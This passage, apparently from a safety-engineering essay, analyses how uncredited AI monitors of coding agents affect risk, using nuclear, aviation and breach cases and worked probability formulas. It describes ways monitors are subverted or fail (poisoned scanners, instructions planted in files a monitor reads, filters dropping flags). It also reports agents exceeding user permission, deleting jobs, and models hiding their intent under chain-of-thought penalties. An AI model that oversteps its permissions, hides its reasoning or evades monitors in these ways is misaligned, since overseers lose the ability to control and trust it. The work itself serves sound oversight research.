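On Cloudflare's newer software, the bot detector's data file grew past a size limit in the program that handles web traffic, and that program failed. Requests for ordinary pages returned errors although nothing was wrong with the pages. The fault also interfered with access control. When customers tried to change the settings of Access, Cloudflare's product for controlling who can log in to a company's systems, their changes failed or spread very slowly.

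A monitor can share models and prompts with other parts of the system, as well as servers. Anthropic's classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and judges agents that are also Claude models. In a test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which does not clearly permit overwriting the project's history. The classifier repeated a misjudgement that the agent had already made.

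In the running example, this would become a problem for a credited safeguard if the company also used the monitor's model to write the summaries that engineers read before approving a change. If an update made the model too ready to assume permission, the monitor would stop flagging changes the user had not permitted, and the summaries would describe them as things the user had asked for. A shared log could also weaken the engineers' review. If the monitor writes so much to the log that the oldest lines disappear, an engineer may approve a change without seeing the command that made it dangerous.

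Anthropic reduces one kind of sharing by hiding the agent's explanations and the output of its tools from the classifier, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. The agent's explanations therefore cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, and hostile text in a web page cannot reach it through the tools' output. But the classifier sometimes lacks the information to identify where a detail came from. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, for example, the classifier cannot distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up.

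A shared fault is most dangerous when it both creates the need for a safety response and weakens that response. At the Rancho Seco reactor in March 1978, a power supply for some of the plant's instruments failed. The reactor lost its main supply of water to the steam generators and shut down. Inaccurate instruments then showed that a steam generator had enough water, so the operators did not promptly turn on the emergency supply, and the generator dried out. The NRC put the chance of core damage at about 30%, one of the highest figures in the programme's history.

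### The monitor's own access

The monitor in the running example has to read what every agent does, so it sees all the passwords that appear in the agents' commands, even if the company has given each agent only the passwords it needs. An attacker who takes over the monitor therefore gets around the access restrictions without breaking into any agent.

Attackers used this route against the European Commission in March 2026. The Commission received a compromised version of Trivy, a tool that scans software for security weaknesses, through its normal updates. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that this was how the attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts. The key also had management rights over other accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers moved into them. The attackers attached a new access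 key to an existing user to avoid detection, and the first alerts came five days after they stole the original key. By then, or soon after, they had taken about 92 gigabytes of compressed data relating to websites of up to 71 clients.

The Next Web's *Hackers breached the European Commission by poisoning the security tool* reported that, two days after the initial theft, the same group put malicious code into all 35 published versions of a second security scanner. Scanners and monitors make good targets because they run automatically and sit near valuable secrets.

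These attackers altered the scanner's code. An attacker may be able to subvert an AI monitor without changing its code, by putting instructions in a file that the monitor reads. If the monitor can only raise an alert, the worst result is probably a missed or false alarm. If it can also run commands or cancel passwords, the attacker gains control of a second agent, often with wider access than the first.

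### When a monitor's verdicts become rewards

A fault in training can affect every later job that a model does, whereas the faults described so far affect a job or a system while it is running. The training fault starts when a developer, on purpose or by accident, lets an oversight component's verdict influence the model's reward. The model may then learn to hide misconduct instead of avoiding it.

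*Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a monitor that read a coding agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes as it works), actions and outputs. The monitor was very good at spotting attempts to cheat on software tests. When OpenAI penalised the "bad thoughts" themselves, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the model hid its intent. The monitor would therefore have reported less misconduct in a model that was still misbehaving.

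In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally put some of its models under this kind of pressure. Some of its graders, which are models that score training attempts to help set the reward, had access to the chains of thought of the models they were scoring. These graders were not the deployed monitors that watch agents at work. OpenAI found the error with a detection system that it built and ran over past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of training attempts.

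OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation that had seen an early draft, examined the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI compared the scores that graders gave with and without access to the reasoning, and found no easily measurable difference. A standard score of how well monitors can read a model's reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for a smaller case, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no effect on that score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

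Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI, and estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. Its remaining concern was about rare behaviour. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, that would be about 15 in every million attempts overall. This is too few to show up in average scores, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood thought it unlikely (roughly 3%) that the training had suppressed such signs.

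OpenAI had also tested how much pressure it takes to change a model's reasoning, and all but one of these experiments used more affected attempts than any released model had received. Redwood found this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but rare admissions might respond differently. It argued that even a tiny fraction of a very large training run could exceed the training in most published research on the subject. However, its calculation used 150 attempts in a million, while 0.1% of 1.5% is 15 in a million, so its figure was ten times too high and its argument is weaker than it looks. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they thought its scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons, so the reassurance depends partly on trusting the company.

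If the scenario were true, a deployed monitor would lose more of its value as evidence than as a barrier. Redwood expected a model's reasoning to still reveal most attempts at damaging actions, because the grader would have discouraged only the mention of goals. But the safety argument's claims about what the model is inclined to do would be weaker. In the running example, the agent's explanation of a change could also become less informative to the engineers who rely on it, which would make human approval a weaker safeguard.

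Withholding credit from a monitor may make this kind of error more likely. The training error that exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning at Anthropic also affected two other models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* observed that Anthropic's risk report relied little on readable reasoning, and that keeping it readable had therefore not been a top priority. That priority is reasonable only if nothing else in the argument depends on the reasoning, but Anthropic used findings from its monitors as evidence of how its models behave.

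Preventing accidental grading would not entirely remove the problem. Redwood pointed out that rewarding a model's visible answers can also change how it reasons, and that models trained on the outputs of earlier models may inherit their flaws. Redwood thought either effect could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

### One sequence as an event tree

An event tree starts from one event and splits at each later point where things can go well or badly. Multiplying the chances along a path gives the frequency of that outcome. *An interpretation of accident precursor data* describes how the NRC programme uses event trees to work out what else would have had to fail for an observed event to become an accident.

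Suppose the company's monitor wrongly stops 100 jobs a year partway through a database update. In 90 cases, an engineer restores the records from a backup and restarts the agent with its original permissions. The company loses an hour or two, and the sequence ends.

In the other ten cases, the agent cannot repair the half-converted records with the permissions it has. The engineer wants the job finished and restarts it with permission to alter and delete records in the live database, so the access restrictions no longer protect those records.

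The agent completes the conversion in eight of these ten jobs. In the other two, it mistakes the unconverted records for leftover copies and proposes to delete them. Both proposals need approval from engineers. If engineers accept one harmful change in 20, as in the earlier example, the company loses customer data through this sequence about once every ten years.

Without the monitor, the company faced three harmful changes a year, which at the same failure rate meant 0.15 losses a year. The false stops add two more harmful changes and raise the total to 0.25 losses a year, before subtracting any losses the monitor prevents. The safety case would still list access restrictions and human approval as the only two safeguards, without showing that the monitor had removed one and increased the demand on the other.

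The result depends heavily on how often engineers reject a dangerous command. When Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command partway through a coding session, they rejected it only 13.6% of the time. If the company's engineers did no better, the two extra changes would cause about 1.7 losses a year instead of 0.1. The testers were not working on their own projects, so engineers protecting their own company's data may do better. But an engineer who has just widened an agent's permissions to let it repair a database expects changes to that database, and so may be less likely to reject a harmful one.

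The step where permissions widen is also realistic. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let the agent run either any command or programs that can do almost anything. Auto mode suspends these rules because they would let commands skip the classifier, but they apply again when the user changes modes. A user who leaves auto mode out of frustration with false blocks can therefore give the agent more freedom than it had in auto mode. Anthropic does not report how often false blocks lead users to switch.

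Suppose that the sequence happens once and the engineer rejects the deletion. The approval log would show a success, with one harmful change proposed and refused. An analyst using the NRC's method would take the false stop, the wider permissions and the agent's mistake as given, and estimate how likely the remaining safeguard was to fail. The result is one in 20, compared with one in 1,000 at the moment of the false stop. The event is a precursor in the second sense, and the analyst would need the monitor's records of the stop and the restart to recognise it. If the monitor logged the false stop as a suspicious job successfully interrupted, the analyst would probably look for the cause in the wrong place.

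## What happens when people act on an uncredited alarm?

A monitor that could only send messages would still influence the engineers who received them, even though it could not stop a job or cancel a password itself. In safety engineering, an operator cue is a signal that leads a person to act or not to act. The absence of a signal can also be a cue, as when an engineer approves a change because no monitor has flagged it.

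People can respond to a monitor in three ways that affect safety. An engineer may act on an alarm, which helps if the alarm is true and may cause damage if it is false. An engineer may assume a job is safe because the monitor raised no alarm. And engineers may check everything less carefully because they know there is a monitor. In the running example, the safety case relies on human approval, and any of these responses could change how well that approval works.

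### False readings during a nuclear fire

A fire in a nuclear power plant can produce false cues, so nuclear engineers have a method for dealing with them. When cable insulation burns, the wires can short-circuit or break, and control room instruments may then show readings unrelated to the state of the reactor. Operators who respond correctly to those readings can make the emergency worse.

In 2012, the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, published a guide to analyzing human error during fires, *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines* (NUREG-1921). It defines an "undesired action" as one that an operator takes with good intentions but that doesn't suit the situation and makes it worse. For example, an emergency procedure may have operators stop certain cooling pumps once pressure in the reactor's cooling system is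 above 275 pounds per square inch. If a damaged gauge reads too high and the pressure is really lower, the operators could cut off cooling to the core.

Analysts look through the plant's alarm and emergency procedures for steps like this, where a false reading could lead to a harmful action. They can drop a step if several instruments would have to fail together to mislead the operators, or if the procedure has the operators verify the reading first in a way that would still work during the fire. They drop the pump example because the plant has two gauges for that pressure. But they keep the step where a single false alarm about a pump's motor could lead an operator to lock out a working pump.

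For the remaining steps, analysts normally assume that the false reading will always mislead the operator, so the analysis doesn't rely on optimism about people recognizing a false alarm. They use a lower probability only if they can justify it, and they separately assess the chance that someone will notice the mistake and restart the pump.

The company in the running example could review its monitor's alerts in the same way. Suppose the engineer on duty immediately cancels any password the monitor flags as leaked. A false alert could then do as much damage as it would if the monitor cancelled passwords automatically. Requiring the engineer to first look for unusual logins would help, but only if the login records come from somewhere other than the monitor.

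EPRI and NRC report that analysts who examine emergency procedures for the effects of a single failed instrument find that it would lead to few harmful actions, if any. This is partly because nuclear plants have duplicate gauges and procedures with built-in checks. An engineer who receives an AI monitor's alert may be able to check it only against the monitor's own explanation or a summary that the same model wrote. These are not independent in the way separate gauges are, so the nuclear finding is less reassuring for AI companies.

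### When a credited action needs an uncredited signal

NUREG/CR-6850 required fire analysts to assume that an action would fail if it depended on instruments that the fire could have made unreliable, unless they could document another reliable source of information. EPRI and NRC generally kept this rule. If operators have no usable cue for an action, the analyst sets the action's probability of failure to 1, even if the operators are well trained.

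Operators also need enough time. The analyst adds up the delay before the cue appears, the time operators need to work out what is wrong, and the time they need to respond. If the total is longer than the time in which the action would still help, the action gets no credit.

Suppose the company adds a claim to its safety case that an engineer will stop any runaway job within 20 minutes. If engineers learn about runaway jobs only from the monitor, the claim depends entirely on the monitor. If the monitor misses three runaway jobs in ten, engineers will fail to stop at least three in ten, however quickly they respond to alerts. The company is then claiming risk reduction for an action that nobody would take without the monitor, even though it claims none for the monitor itself.

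Partial dependence is harder to notice. In the running example, engineers wrongly accept one harmful change in 20. Suppose the company measured that rate while the monitor was marking suspicious changes before the engineers reviewed them. The monitor marked 80% of harmful changes, and the engineers wrongly accepted 1% of those, but they wrongly accepted 21% of the harmful changes that it left unmarked. Overall, they accepted

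0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%.

If the monitor stopped working and the engineers did not change their habits, they would accept 21% of harmful changes. With three such changes a year, the expected number of losses would rise from 0.15 to 0.63. The 5% figure correctly measured the engineers and the monitor together, but the safety case attributes it to the engineers alone.

### The Überlingen collision

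On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near the German town of Überlingen, and all 71 people on board died. One air traffic controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft. His radar system had a conflict alert, which warns controllers when two aircraft are about to get too close. European policy treats such alerts as extra protection, which planners ignore when deciding how much traffic a controller can handle.

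*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, describes a conflict alert with a visual part and an acoustic part. The visual warning should have appeared on the controller's screens two minutes before the aircraft came within 6.5 nautical miles of each other. But technicians were changing the airspace layout in the software on the night of the accident, and they had switched the workstations to a fallback mode in which the visual warning did not work.

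The acoustic warning was still available because it used a separate connection to a loudspeaker. The computer issued it 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room heard it. Later technical checks found no malfunction.

The controller knew that the system was in fallback mode and remembered that he had to keep aircraft at least seven nautical miles apart instead of five. But he did not fully know which functions the mode removed, and neither did most of the Zurich controllers whom investigators interviewed. A memorandum mentioned the fallback mode without explaining that the visual warning would be off. Both night-shift controllers told investigators that they had not known of the written instructions, and the system manager's spoken briefing also left out the details. A screen without warnings therefore looked the same whether there was no conflict or the alert was not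 working.

The controller also had too much to do. His colleague was resting, a practice management had tolerated for years, and the controller was moving between two workstations to deal with a delayed Airbus. The BFU concluded that the visual warning would have drawn his attention to the two aircraft early enough for him to keep them apart with a simple instruction. It also concluded that losing the warning need not have reduced safety if the company had compensated for it, for example with a second controller.

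Another control centre, in Karlsruhe, did receive a conflict alert in time, more than two minutes before the collision. Its controllers tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. The technicians had switched off Zurich's direct lines, and when the lines came back, less than a minute before the collision, three calls from Karlsruhe went unanswered. BFU thought it very probable that the Zurich controller ignored the ringing because nobody had told him the phones were working again. Under the rules, the Karlsruhe controllers could not instruct the aircraft without first reaching him.

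When the Zurich controller finally noticed the conflict, he told the Tupolev to descend. The onboard collision-avoidance systems independently told the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. According to the BFU, his instruction would still have prevented the collision if the onboard systems had not also reacted. A late human response can therefore conflict with one already under way. In the running example, an engineer who receives an alert late might start restoring a database from a backup while the agent is repairing the same records.

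At Überlingen, the controller may have stopped looking for conflicts because he expected the system to warn him, but the investigation did not establish this. Distraction and a heavy workload could explain why he missed the conflict even if he had never used a conflict alert. The evidence about the company is stronger. It removed a warning without clearly telling controllers or adding another check in its place.

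### Delays after a true alarm

A person who receives a true alarm may still doubt it. NETALERT's *Safety nets at the 12th ICAO Air Navigation Conference* (2013), an issue of a newsletter about air traffic warning systems, describes a controller who saw a conflict alert for two large passenger aircraft. He expected one to pass safely behind the other, so he waited 42 seconds before acting. That left 15 seconds before the aircraft's onboard systems intervened.

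Those 15 seconds were not enough to sort out a misunderstanding. The controller told one crew to turn 40 degrees left, and the pilot read it back as four degrees. The second crew didn't acknowledge its instruction, so the controller had to repeat that one too. Both crews then followed their onboard systems, and the aircraft passed 0.8 nautical miles apart horizontally and 1,080 feet vertically.

A faster response worked at Lyon airport in 2010. A Boeing 737 was descending too low on its approach when a warning appeared in the control tower, and the controller immediately told the crew to abandon the landing. The aircraft had come down to 250 feet above the ground, about 1.4 nautical miles from the runway, and its own ground warning system had not gone off.

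These two incidents were chosen to make a point about prompt responses, so they can't show how often controllers hesitate. The controller in the first incident also didn't have to obey the alert blindly, since international procedures require controllers to assess an alert without delay and act if necessary. But assessment takes time, and the person doing it usually doesn't know how much is left.

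An engineer who receives alerts about AI agents has even more reason to doubt them. In the earlier example, the monitor raised about 50 false alarms a day and at most one true one, so the engineer would be right to expect any particular alarm to be false. But if they therefore leave alarms until the end of the shift, the monitor's probability of failure on demand could be close to 1 for harm that happens within an hour, even with a detection rate of 90%.

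### What silence is worth

Suppose an engineer is about to approve a difficult database change and, from experience with similar changes, estimates a 10% chance of a serious problem. The monitor, which has a 1% false alarm rate, has checked the change and not flagged it. How much this should reassure the engineer depends mostly on the monitor's detection rate.

Of 1,000 such changes, about 100 have a problem and 900 do not. The monitor wrongly flags nine of the harmless changes and leaves the other 891 unflagged. If it detects 90% of problems, it misses ten harmful changes, so the chance that an unflagged change has a problem is 10 out of 901, or 1.1%. If it detects only 30% of problems, it misses 70, and the chance rises to 70 out of 961, or 7.3%.

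For a prior probability *p*, detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*, the general formula is

P(problem | silence) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

If the monitor has a 90% detection rate, its silence lowers the estimated risk from 10% to about 1.1%. With a 30% rate, silence lowers it only to about 7%. If the monitor has crashed and the engineer doesn't know, the detection rate is zero and the risk is still 10%. The Zurich controller likewise didn't know that the visual warning wasn't working.

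An engineer is unlikely to learn a monitor's detection rate from ordinary experience. In this example, 90 of every 99 alarms (91%) from the better monitor are true, compared with 30 of 39 (77%) from the worse one. Both would seem fairly trustworthy to someone who mostly remembers the alarms, but with the worse monitor, an unflagged change is more than six times as likely to have a problem. The engineer finds out about the missed problems only if they cause visible damage or someone else discovers them.

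Engineers also need to know the detection rate that testing found for the kind of change they are reviewing. A monitor might catch 90% of attempts to steal passwords but only 30% of careless deletions. If the company reports only that it catches "most" harmful actions, an engineer approving a deletion will probably put too much trust in the absence of an alarm.

### When people check less

If the monitor is good, engineers can sensibly spend less time checking changes it hasn't flagged and more on those it has. The risk goes up only if the extra problems they miss by checking less outweigh those the monitor helps them catch.

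Suppose that engineers working without a monitor miss five of the 100 problems in the same 1,000 changes, and that with a monitor they catch every problem it flags. If the monitor detects 90% of the problems, the engineers must find the other ten unaided. They could miss half of those before the company was worse off than without a monitor. If the monitor detects only 30%, 70 problems remain, and the engineers could miss only about 7% of them before the company was worse off.

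Suppose having a monitor doubles the rate at which engineers miss unflagged problems, to 10%. Total misses fall from five to one with the better monitor but rise to seven with the worse one. The worse monitor has made the company less safe, even though all of its flags were useful. This would not show up in the safety case if it still used the old 5% figure for human approval.

To measure how much people would relax because of a monitor, a company would have to have engineers review similar changes with and without one and compare how many problems they missed. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers usually failed to reject a dangerous command, but the result does not separate the effect of a monitor from ordinary inattention.

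Working conditions could matter as much as trust. BFU observed that on a normal quiet night, Zurich controllers were more likely to lose track of the traffic from too little work than from too much. People also tend to see what they expect when their attention is divided. An engineer who spends months approving harmless changes may be in a similar position, since nearly everything they see confirms that the agents are behaving well.

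A company can relax its checks too. The year before the collision, the same Zurich controller had been working alone when he misjudged the distance two aircraft needed to cross safely. The investigators drew a parallel between the two events. In both, no second controller was there to catch a mistake, which made the conflict alert more valuable. They did not find that managers had let controllers work alone because of the alert. But a manager who sees a monitor catching mistakes could easily conclude that one approver is enough, and a later engineer might not realise that the decision depended on the monitor.

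### How few flags reach a person

AI companies often put filters between a monitor and the people who review its flags, because no team could read everything the monitor picks out. But reviewers can then infer less from not receiving a flag, since the filter may have discarded it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview report describes a filter that discards 95% of the flags from one of the company's offline monitors. A summarising tool then passes about 30 summaries of agents' work to a researcher each week. Across this monitor and a second one, researchers review roughly 50 records of agents' work by hand each week.

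The filter can discard important flags. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs running on Anthropic's computers. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the later stages did not pass them on to researchers. Anthropic thought this was probably because the filter focused on the main sabotage pathways. The company in the running example worries most about agents damaging live systems, so incidents like these would be among the most important for it to see.

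In one test, Anthropic added five transcripts of staged attacks to a day's traffic, and four reached the end of the process. That is encouraging, but with only five transcripts, the true share that would reach the end could be well under half or almost 100%. Anthropic did not run a similar test on its other monitor's filter, and it regularly changes the filters without checking how many true flags they lose.

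Suppose a filter passes on 80% of the true flags and discards 95% of the false ones. Adding it to the better monitor in the silence example would cut the detection rate from 90% to 72% and the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.05%. More than 99% of the flags that reached an engineer would then be true, but the chance of a problem when the monitor was silent would rise from 1.1% to 3.0%. The engineers would probably be much more impressed by the monitor, even though they would have less reason to trust its silence.

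Reviewers still have to judge correctly what gets through the filters. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI, points out that outsiders can't assess how effective monitoring is overall at Anthropic or OpenAI from what the companies publish. It recommends that they report the share of staged attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. Anthropic has said that it has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models. It expects them to catch blatant cases, but not to reliably catch subtle ones where the evidence is ambiguous.

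Reviewing alarms can also take people away from credited work. If there are 50 false alarms a day and an engineer needs ten minutes to dismiss each one, they take more than eight hours a day. In the running example, alarms go to the engineer on duty, who may also be approving risky changes. EPRI and NRC deal with a similar conflict by checking that a plant has enough staff for everything the analysis credits. For example, a member of the fire brigade can't also be responsible for operating a valve by hand during the same fire. By that standard, the company should not credit an engineer with careful approval during an incident if that engineer also has to investigate the monitor's alarms.

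### Pausing unless the alarm is false

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI adopted a rule that gives staff less time to decide whether an alert is real. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert and pages the safety, security and research teams when it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

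OpenAI's procedure makes pausing the default, whereas the controller who waited 42 seconds needed a reason to act. This should help most with ambiguous alarms, which people might otherwise keep investigating while the activity continues. OpenAI's wording, "expected to pause", leaves some room for judgement. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the procedure a little more strongly, as a call for teams to pause immediately once the 30 minutes are up.

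The 30 minutes are only part of the delay. OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity, so about an hour could pass before anyone pauses the work. Going by OpenAI's reconstruction of the Hugging Face incident, that would have left ample time before the breach, but an hour would be far too long to stop an agent from deleting a database. A fire analyst would compare the whole delay with the time available for each kind of harm and credit the pause only for harms it could come soon enough to prevent.

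Pausing a large training run is expensive, so a team that has seen several false alarms may become too willing to dismiss the next one as false. The rule's requirement for a conclusive answer protects against this only if someone later checks the dismissed alarms. The rule also works only if someone answers the page, because it relies on the teams to pause the run.

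## How can the monitor's influence on overall risk be bounded?

A company that runs an uncredited monitor should check that its safety argument would hold if the monitor had never existed, and that its system would be safe enough if the monitor ran but caught nothing. It needs both checks because it can pass either one and fail the other.

### Deleting the monitor from the argument

Removal analysis means redoing the safety argument as if the monitor, and everything that came from it, were absent. The company in the running example would remove the monitor, the evidence it produced and the human actions its alerts prompt. Removing only the monitor doesn't change the argument, because the safety case claims no risk reduction from it, but also removing the evidence and the human actions may change the argument a lot.

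The company's evidence is that none of 40 harmful changes took effect in six months, but the monitor paused 30 of the jobs before an engineer decided on them. The engineers' decisions on the other ten show, with 95% confidence, only that human approval's probability of failure on demand is below about 26%. If human approval had handled all 40, that limit would be about 7%. The analyst may also have to discard any of the ten decisions in which the monitor had marked the change before the engineer rejected it.

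A cautious analyst deletes the monitor's evidence where it supports the safety case, but keeps it when estimating the number of demands, where it counts against the system. The company knows about the 30 paused jobs only because the monitor flagged them. Without those flags, the analyst would count ten harmful changes in six months instead of 40, and the agents would look four times safer.

The analyst then assigns a failure probability of 1 to any human action that only the monitor prompts, such as stopping a runaway job within 20 minutes, and checks whether the conclusion still follows.

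*Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) describes a similar tool for safety arguments in general. It treats a safety case as a tree of claims, strategies and evidence. An analyst assigns a level of confidence to each part, calculates the confidence in the top claim, and finds the parts where more confidence would help most. The analyst could use the same calculation to see how far confidence in the top claim falls when the monitor's evidence is removed. But an uncredited monitor does not appear in the tree, so the analyst first has to trace which evidence came from it.

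That tracing is the weak point of removal analysis. Engineers who have read a year of alerts may have learned from them which changes are dangerous, and nobody can remove that knowledge. Developers may also add training because of a monitor's findings, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, and they cannot easily undo it. In such cases the company can only note the dependence on the monitor or collect new evidence without it.

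### A monitor that catches nothing

Setting the monitor's detection rate to zero and leaving the rest of the risk calculation unchanged removes the monitor's benefits but doesn't account for the harm it can do. A monitor that misses every harmful job can still pause harmless ones, and engineers can still feel reassured when it raises no alarms.

The same problem arises with physical safeguards. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the example of engineers who add a fire suppression system to an electronics bay. The engineers must then consider what could happen if that system fails, and they repeat the analysis until the list of hazards and requirements stops changing.

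For an AI monitor, a simple formula can cover these effects. Let *L* be the number of demands a year without the monitor, and *p* the probability that the credited safeguards together fail on one of them. The expected number of harmful events is then *L* × *p* a year. Switching on the monitor changes this in three ways:

- It adds *m* demands a year, for example when a false stop leads to a risky repair.
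- It changes the credited safeguards' failure probability from *p* to *p′*, for example because engineers check unflagged changes less carefully.
- Its own interventions directly cause *h* harmful events a year, which the credited safeguards have no chance to stop.

If the monitor prevents no harm at all, the expected number of harmful events a year is

*R* = (*L* + *m*) × *p′* + *h*.

The earlier event tree, in which false stops raised losses from 0.15 to 0.25 a year, is the same sum with *L* = 3, *m* = 2, *p′* = 0.05 and *h* = 0.

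Suppose, using a new set of illustrative figures, that the company faces ten demands a year. The access restrictions fail to stop one in ten, and engineers wrongly accept one in ten of those, so *p* = 0.01. Without the monitor, the company should expect 0.1 harmful events a year, or one every ten years.

With the monitor running, suppose there are two extra demands a year, and engineers who trust it wrongly accept 15% of harmful changes instead of 10%. That makes *p′* = 0.015. Suppose also that the monitor's interventions cause one harmful event every 200 years, so *h* = 0.005. Then

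*R* = 12 × 0.015 + 0.005 = 0.185.

A monitor that caught nothing would nearly double the risk. More than half of the increase would come from engineers checking the original ten demands less carefully.

A real monitor would prevent some of this harm. Of the 0.185 events, 0.18 are harmful changes that get past the credited safeguards, and the monitor has a chance to stop those. To bring the total back to 0.1, it has to stop 0.085 of them, or about 47%. In general, the share it must stop to break even is

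[(*L* + *m*) × *p′* + *h* − *L* × *p*] / [(*L* + *m*) × *p′*].

A monitor with a 90% detection rate may still fall short of the 47%. Testers measured the 90% on harmful jobs of all kinds, whereas the 47% applies to harmful changes that have already got past the access restrictions and convinced an engineer, and those are probably harder than average to recognise. Flags that arrive after the damage also don't count towards the 47%.

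### How much each input matters

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Assumption changed | Harmful events a year without the monitor | With a monitor that prevents nothing | Share it must stop to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.185 | 47% |
| *L* = 5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 57% |
| *L* = 100 | 1 | 1.535 | 35% |
| *p* = 0.001 and *p′* = 0.0015 | 0.01 | 0.023 | 72% |
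| *m* = 0 | 0.1 | 0.155 | 37% |
| *m* = 10 | 0.1 | 0.305 | 68% |
| *p′* = 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 21% |
| *p′* = 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.605 | 84% |
| *h* = 0 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 44% |
| *h* = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 100% |

If engineers relax enough to raise *p′* to 0.05, a monitor that catches nothing multiplies the risk by six. The monitor's interventions can also cause harm. When *h* is 0.1, the monitor must stop all other harmful events to break even, and above 0.1 no detection rate can offset the harm it does. More reliable credited safeguards make the monitor harder to justify. If they are ten times as reliable, the monitor has less harm to prevent, but its interventions are as dangerous as before.

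*R* is an upper bound only if each input is also an upper bound, and some of the inputs are easy to underestimate. The company has to measure *p′* on harmful changes that the monitor did not flag, under conditions where engineers believe the monitor is working. In the earlier example of partial dependence, the bound must use the 21% failure rate for unflagged changes, because the overall 5% rate already includes the monitor's help.

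The extra demands may also be harder than the original ones, particularly if somebody has just widened an agent's permissions to repair a half-finished job. If the credited safeguards have a one in ten chance of failing on each of the two extra demands, the total rises from 0.185 to 0.355.

Some inputs are much easier to estimate from data than others. The company can get a reasonable estimate of *m* by counting false stops in its logs and tracking what happened after each. But to distinguish a failure probability of 0.015 from one of 0.01 at conventional levels of statistical confidence, it would have to plant about 7,700 harmful changes with the monitor and another 7,700 without it. Showing with 95% confidence that *h* is at most 0.005 would take about 600 years of operation without a harmful intervention.

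Testing the software before release would not fill that gap. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) report in *Software safety* that statistical testing can generally demonstrate failure rates no lower than one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 an hour. An *h* of 0.005 a year is less than one in a million an hour. A developer would therefore do better to bound *h* by restricting what the monitor can do. For example, if the monitor cannot cancel passwords, the company does not need statistical evidence that it will rarely cancel the wrong one.

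### When safeguards fail on the same demands

The value of *p* in the example is the product of two failure probabilities, which is correct only if the access restrictions and the engineers fail independently. Independence matters for the monitor too. Suppose the credited safeguards together fail on one demand in 100 and the monitor fails on one in ten. If the monitor fails independently of the credited safeguards, they all fail together on one demand in 1,000. But if the monitor misses every change that gets past the credited safeguards, they all fail together on one in 100.

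One in 100 is the highest possible figure, because joint failures cannot be more frequent than failures of the more reliable safeguard. In general, if two safeguards fail with probabilities *a* and *b*, then

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(*a*, *b*).

These limits, called the Fréchet bounds, need no assumption about how the failures are related, but they can be very wide. A monitor that succeeds on 90% of all demands might stop 90% of what gets past the credited safeguards, or none of it. The break-even point of 47% lies between the two, so the monitor's average performance is not enough to determine whether it makes the company safer.

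*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) applies the same mathematics to evidence. Suppose an assessor is 49% confident in each of two supporting claims. The combined confidence is 74% if the claims are independent, but it could be as low as 49% if both settle the same concerns, or as high as 98% if they settle entirely different ones.

Strong evidence narrows the range, but someone must still justify the assumption of independence. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. With only 90% confidence that the methods are diverse enough, they multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%. This is lower than the figure for testing alone, which seems too harsh, since testing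 is still evidence even if the analysis adds nothing. Their more cautious rule for overlapping evidence takes the larger of the two original figures, which would give 95%.

Engineers often want an estimate somewhere between full independence and the worst case. The beta-factor model provides one by assuming that a share β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all similar components at once. For two identical components that each fail with probability *q*,

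P(both fail) = β × *q* + [(1 − β) × *q*]².

If the access restrictions and the engineers each fail on one demand in ten, and 10% of those failures have a shared cause, both fail on 0.01 + 0.0081 = 0.0181 of demands. Without the monitor, the company would then expect 0.18 harmful events a year, instead of the 0.1 it would expect if the failures were independent. The proportional increase is larger for more reliable components. If each failed on one demand in 100, the same 10% share of shared-cause failures would make joint failures about 11 times as common as under independence.

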